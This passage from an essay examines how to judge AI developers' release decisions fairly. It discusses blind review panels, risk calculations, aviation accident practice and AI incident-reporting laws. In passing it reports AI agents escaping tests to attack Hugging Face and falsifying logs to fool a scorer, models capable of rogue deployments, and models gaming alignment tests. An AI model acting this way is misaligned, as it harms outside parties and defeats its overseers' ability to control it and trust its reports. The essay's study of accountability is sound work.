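Some of the gap may reflect sound reasoning, because an attack can be evidence of facts missing from the file. The organiser can reduce this effect by telling the informed panel to assume the file is complete, though some members won't believe it. Comparing the panels can also reveal leniency. Suppose the blind panel puts the risk at 8% for the developer that skipped a required test, while the informed panel, knowing that nothing went wrong, puts it at 5%.

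### Alternatives, the weight of the outcome and separate ratings

Gordon describes an experiment by Anderson and colleagues (1997) in which judges assessed an auditor who had misjudged a company's prospects. The outcome bias disappeared when the researchers asked the judges to list everyone who would have suffered if the auditor had made a different assessment that turned out to be wrong. But this was only one study, and the researchers didn't ask the judges for probabilities, so the list may have changed how they saw the risk or only how they saw the auditor's duties.

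In the hospital case, withholding the model would have left defenders without it, and other hospitals might have suffered attacks through flaws that it would have helped to find. The developer could also have given the model to vetted defenders for three months before releasing it to everyone. Suppose this would have reduced the benefit to $120 million and the risk by two-thirds. The table gives the benefit minus the expected loss, in millions of dollars:

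| Option | At the developer's 1% | At the blind panel's 3% | At the informed panel's 9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone | 130 | 90 | −30 |
| Release to vetted defenders first | 113 | 100 | 60 |
| Withhold | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Releasing the model to everyone was better than withholding it if the risk was below 7.5%. But the risk had to be below 2.25% for full release to be better than starting with defenders, because at that point the $30 million of lost benefit equals the expected damage avoided. A reviewer who considered only release and withholding would therefore be too lenient. At the blind panel's 3%, starting with defenders was better by only $10 million, so a split panel isn't surprising.

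The reviewers next state how much weight they give to the attack itself. Suppose the logs from the last two weeks of testing are missing, and the blind panel thinks there is a 10% chance that the testers were careless in that period. If careless testing would have made the attack twice as likely, the odds of carelessness rise from 1 to 9 to 2 to 9, or 18%. That is too low to find fault but high enough to justify demanding the logs. Because the report states both the 10% and the doubling, a reader who thinks careless testing would have made the attack five times as likely can redo the calculation and get 36%.

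The report then rates the process and the decision separately. The decision was defensible on this evidence, since five of the twelve blind reviewers would have made it. The process was weak because no document shows that anyone considered starting with defenders, and because the engineer's note never got past the team leader. With a single grade, the reviewers would have to either condemn a defensible choice or play down two failures that the company needs to fix.

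### Decisions that nobody complained about

Suppose the developer made 50 other risk decisions that year that led to no harm, and ten of them were careless. A random sample of ten would include at least one careless decision 92% of the time. An outsider should draw the sample, because a developer that chooses its own examples is likely to choose careful ones. The files on the sampled decisions can later serve as comparison cases for a blind panel.

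Gordon discusses a similar proposal by Beyth-Marom and Zakay (1987), who wanted routine inquiries into more kinds of events, including successes, on the same scale as inquiries into failures. Gordon considers this impractical for commissions of inquiry because their work is so prominent. Asking a panel to read some files takes much less effort.

One developer has already benefited from reviewing work that had seemed uneventful. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* says the company began searching its old test runs after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and it encourages other laboratories to do the same. A routine check of managers' decisions would still be new, because Anthropic was checking what its models had done and began only after another company's accident.

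### What a blind panel can't fix

Nobody can hide a famous incident from a panel of people who follow AI. Gordon thinks that withholding the outcome works best in organisations that routinely review their staff's work. Gordon also discusses a proposal by Jolls, Sunstein and Thaler to conceal the decision-maker's choice instead. Reviewers would know that harm had occurred, but not whether the developer had released the model or withheld it. This works only if both options could have led to harm, and real choices are rarely that clear-cut. Concealing the choice also hides any failure to consider a better option.

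A better solution is to convene the blind panel within a few weeks of every major release. The outcome won't have happened yet, so nobody has to conceal it, and the panel's verdict will already be on file if the model later causes harm. This takes more work, because most of the releases reviewed will never cause serious harm, but it also provides the reviews of uneventful decisions that the last step requires.

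The developer also writes most of the record that reviewers use to judge it. Staff who expect a review may write documents to impress the reviewers and discuss their real doubts in person instead. Outsiders who work inside the company are more likely to hear those doubts. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". The company says evaluators need expertise in testing advanced models and should not hold shares in the developer they evaluate.

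Giving reviewers greater access doesn't necessarily let the public see more. When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, it couldn't publish most of its best evidence, but it included a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Other reviewers should do the same so that readers can at least see what kind of evidence is missing.

Blind reviewers also miss whatever the record leaves out. If the developer never wrote down a weakness, the blind panel may approve the release with confidence, and the attack may be the only clue that something is missing. So after the blind panel answers, investigators who know about the attack should look for anything the file doesn't explain. They can then show any new evidence to a fresh blind panel.

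In the hospital case, suppose the missing logs are found and show that the outside testers stopped after three days of a planned two weeks. A fresh panel reads the file with the logs included and puts the risk at 6%. At that risk, releasing the model to everyone was worth $30 million and starting with defenders was worth $80 million. Only one of the twelve new reviewers would have released it to everyone, so the decision no longer looks defensible for a company that had those logs.

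The person who prepares the file can also bias a panel that doesn't know the outcome. Gordon points out that people who know how a case ended tend to select and present evidence that fits the outcome. The company can reduce this bias by deciding in advance which documents go into every file, and by having someone who hasn't heard about the incident assemble them.

### Estimates made before the outcome

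Outside experts could estimate the risk before a release and file the dated estimate with a third party, so that hindsight can't change it after an incident. Reviewers would then rely less on the developer's own assessment of its model. The estimate only partly makes up for missing evidence, because the experts may not see what the developer withholds.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is an outside assessment that came before a serious incident. It examined the risk of "rogue deployments", in which AI agents operate without the developer's permission, at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, METR concluded that models had the means, motive and opportunity to start minimal rogue deployments at all four companies.

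The report appeared in May, two months before the attack on Hugging Face. It is evidence against any claim that nobody could have imagined OpenAI's agents acting on their own, but it doesn't estimate how likely agents were to break out of a particular test and attack another company. An estimate is most useful to a later reviewer if it names an event, a period and a probability, such as a 2% chance that agents in these tests will gain unauthorised access to an outside system within three months.

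Checking whether such estimates are accurate would take a long time. If 50 releases each have a 1% chance of causing serious harm, there is a 61% chance that none of them will. If the true risk is 3% per release, there is still a 22% chance of no serious harm. Estimators should therefore also predict more common events, such as whether someone will get past a model's safeguards in its first month.

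Cotra worries that talk of auditing and verifying companies' safety claims has run ahead of the science. It is hard to put a confident limit on the risk of losing control of AI even for the next few months, and models may do well on alignment tests because their training taught them to game those tests. An outside estimate could be badly wrong for the same reasons, but it would still be useful in a review of fault because it shows what informed people thought when the developer decided. The estimators should publish their reasons with the number so later reviewers can see whether it was more than a guess.

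Insurers are another possible source, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) suggests that insurers use performance test scores to help set prices for covering AI agents. Insurers could also encourage or require a structured forensic report before settling a major claim.

A premium isn't a reliable estimate yet, though. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, while only one in five businesses in another survey said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. A premium also reflects only the losses the policy covers, which may be a small part of the harm to everyone else.

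### How aviation separates learning from fault

The International Civil Aviation Organization's rules for investigating accidents, in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, make prevention the sole objective and exclude apportioning blame or liability. In the United States, federal law bars people from using any part of a National Transportation Safety Board accident report in a lawsuit for damages. They can still use the factual reports of the board's investigators, so the bar protects the board's analysis and its conclusion about the probable cause.

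This separation encourages candour and lets investigators use hindsight freely. They can recommend a precaution that nobody had reason to take before the accident, and the recommendation won't be treated in court as the board's verdict on the airline.

Wei and Heim found that the US Federal Aviation Administration runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups of workers, including pilots, flight attendants and air traffic controllers. They suggest that AI may also need separate systems, such as a voluntary scheme for sharing safety information and another that lets citizens report problems, leading to audits by a regulator. Trout and colleagues propose a voluntary, anonymised database for AI incidents, modelled on NASA's aviation database.

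AI developers could use the separation between learning and finding fault to escape accountability, by describing every inquiry as a learning exercise and keeping the analysis out of court. This is less of a problem in aviation because regulators can still fine an airline or suspend a pilot's licence, and injured people can still sue. The safety board can also demand evidence, whereas AI developers have mostly chosen their own investigators.

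A rule that protected AI companies' safety reports but gave no one else the power to investigate fault would copy only the lenient half of the system. A fair version would protect candid statements and analysis but leave the underlying facts available to courts and regulators. The panels' verdicts would be part of the fault inquiry, which would need its own power to obtain the record. Staff who destroy or falsify records should lose the protection.

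### What the law requires in late 2026

Current rules require developers to report some incidents and to keep or publish some records. The table's definitions of an incident come from the survey by Sidhu and colleagues.

| Rule | What counts as a reportable incident | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or loss of control of a model, if it causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; or certain deception of the developer by a model | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
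| New York's RAISE Act | The same as in California | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | Death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death and 15 otherwise |

The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. An earlier version tied incidents to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

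Most of these definitions require harm, so the reports will have the same bias towards bad outcomes. California's clause on deception is an exception. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it. Whether the Hugging Face attack would have qualified is debatable. The attack caused no known deaths or injuries, and the agents falsified their logs mainly to fool an automated scorer.

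Developers also have to notice an incident before they can report it. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38% of the incidents.

SB 53's rules on documents are more useful for judging a decision. The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, when they release a new model, a report summarising their assessment of catastrophic risks. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using models internally. A developer that redacts a published document must keep the full version for five years.

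The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring a record made at the time of the decision. Before putting one of the most advanced models on the market, signatories send the EU's AI Office a report that justifies accepting the risks, describes the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, and explains how they decided to proceed. The code also calls for an account of the chain of events and the root causes after a serious incident. Ezell and colleagues, who studied a draft, noted that the EU hadn't said how to do a root cause analysis or what information to base it on.

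None of these rules requires a blind panel, a random sample of decisions that led to no incident, or an outside probability estimate. A developer could comply with every rule and still leave reviewers unable to tell which warnings reached the executives who approved a release.

### What METR's proposals add

In July, METR published proposals for investigating cases in which AI agents act against their developers' intentions. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, companies would log such cases systematically, and independent researchers would lead or closely review investigations of the worst ones. Investigators would ask which safeguards were active, whether agents deceived people or colluded, which parts of training encouraged the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned fixes would work.

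Investigators would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. That is far more access than METR and Redwood had at OpenAI. A full investigation could take weeks or months, so METR suggests that a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner.

The proposals would greatly improve the evidence about AI systems, but most of the questions are about how the models behave. To judge fault, investigators would also have to ask what managers knew, which alternatives they considered and what would have been lost by stopping. They could ask this in staff interviews if the terms of the investigation allowed it.

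An investigation of Anthropic's four incidents could include those questions. Anthropic announced in September that it had signed an agreement with METR to investigate them. METR's list of updates, whose newest entry is dated 5 November, includes no report on these incidents. METR still depends on developers for access, but it doesn't depend on their fees for this work. It announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million over six months, partly to investigate AI incidents.

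All four incidents happened in tests that the same outside partner built, and Anthropic ran the models without the cybersecurity safeguards it adds before release. An investigator could ask who was responsible for checking that each test had no internet connection, how much effort a check would have taken, and whether anyone had seen signs of a problem before January. Someone who had never heard of the incidents could then judge the answers.
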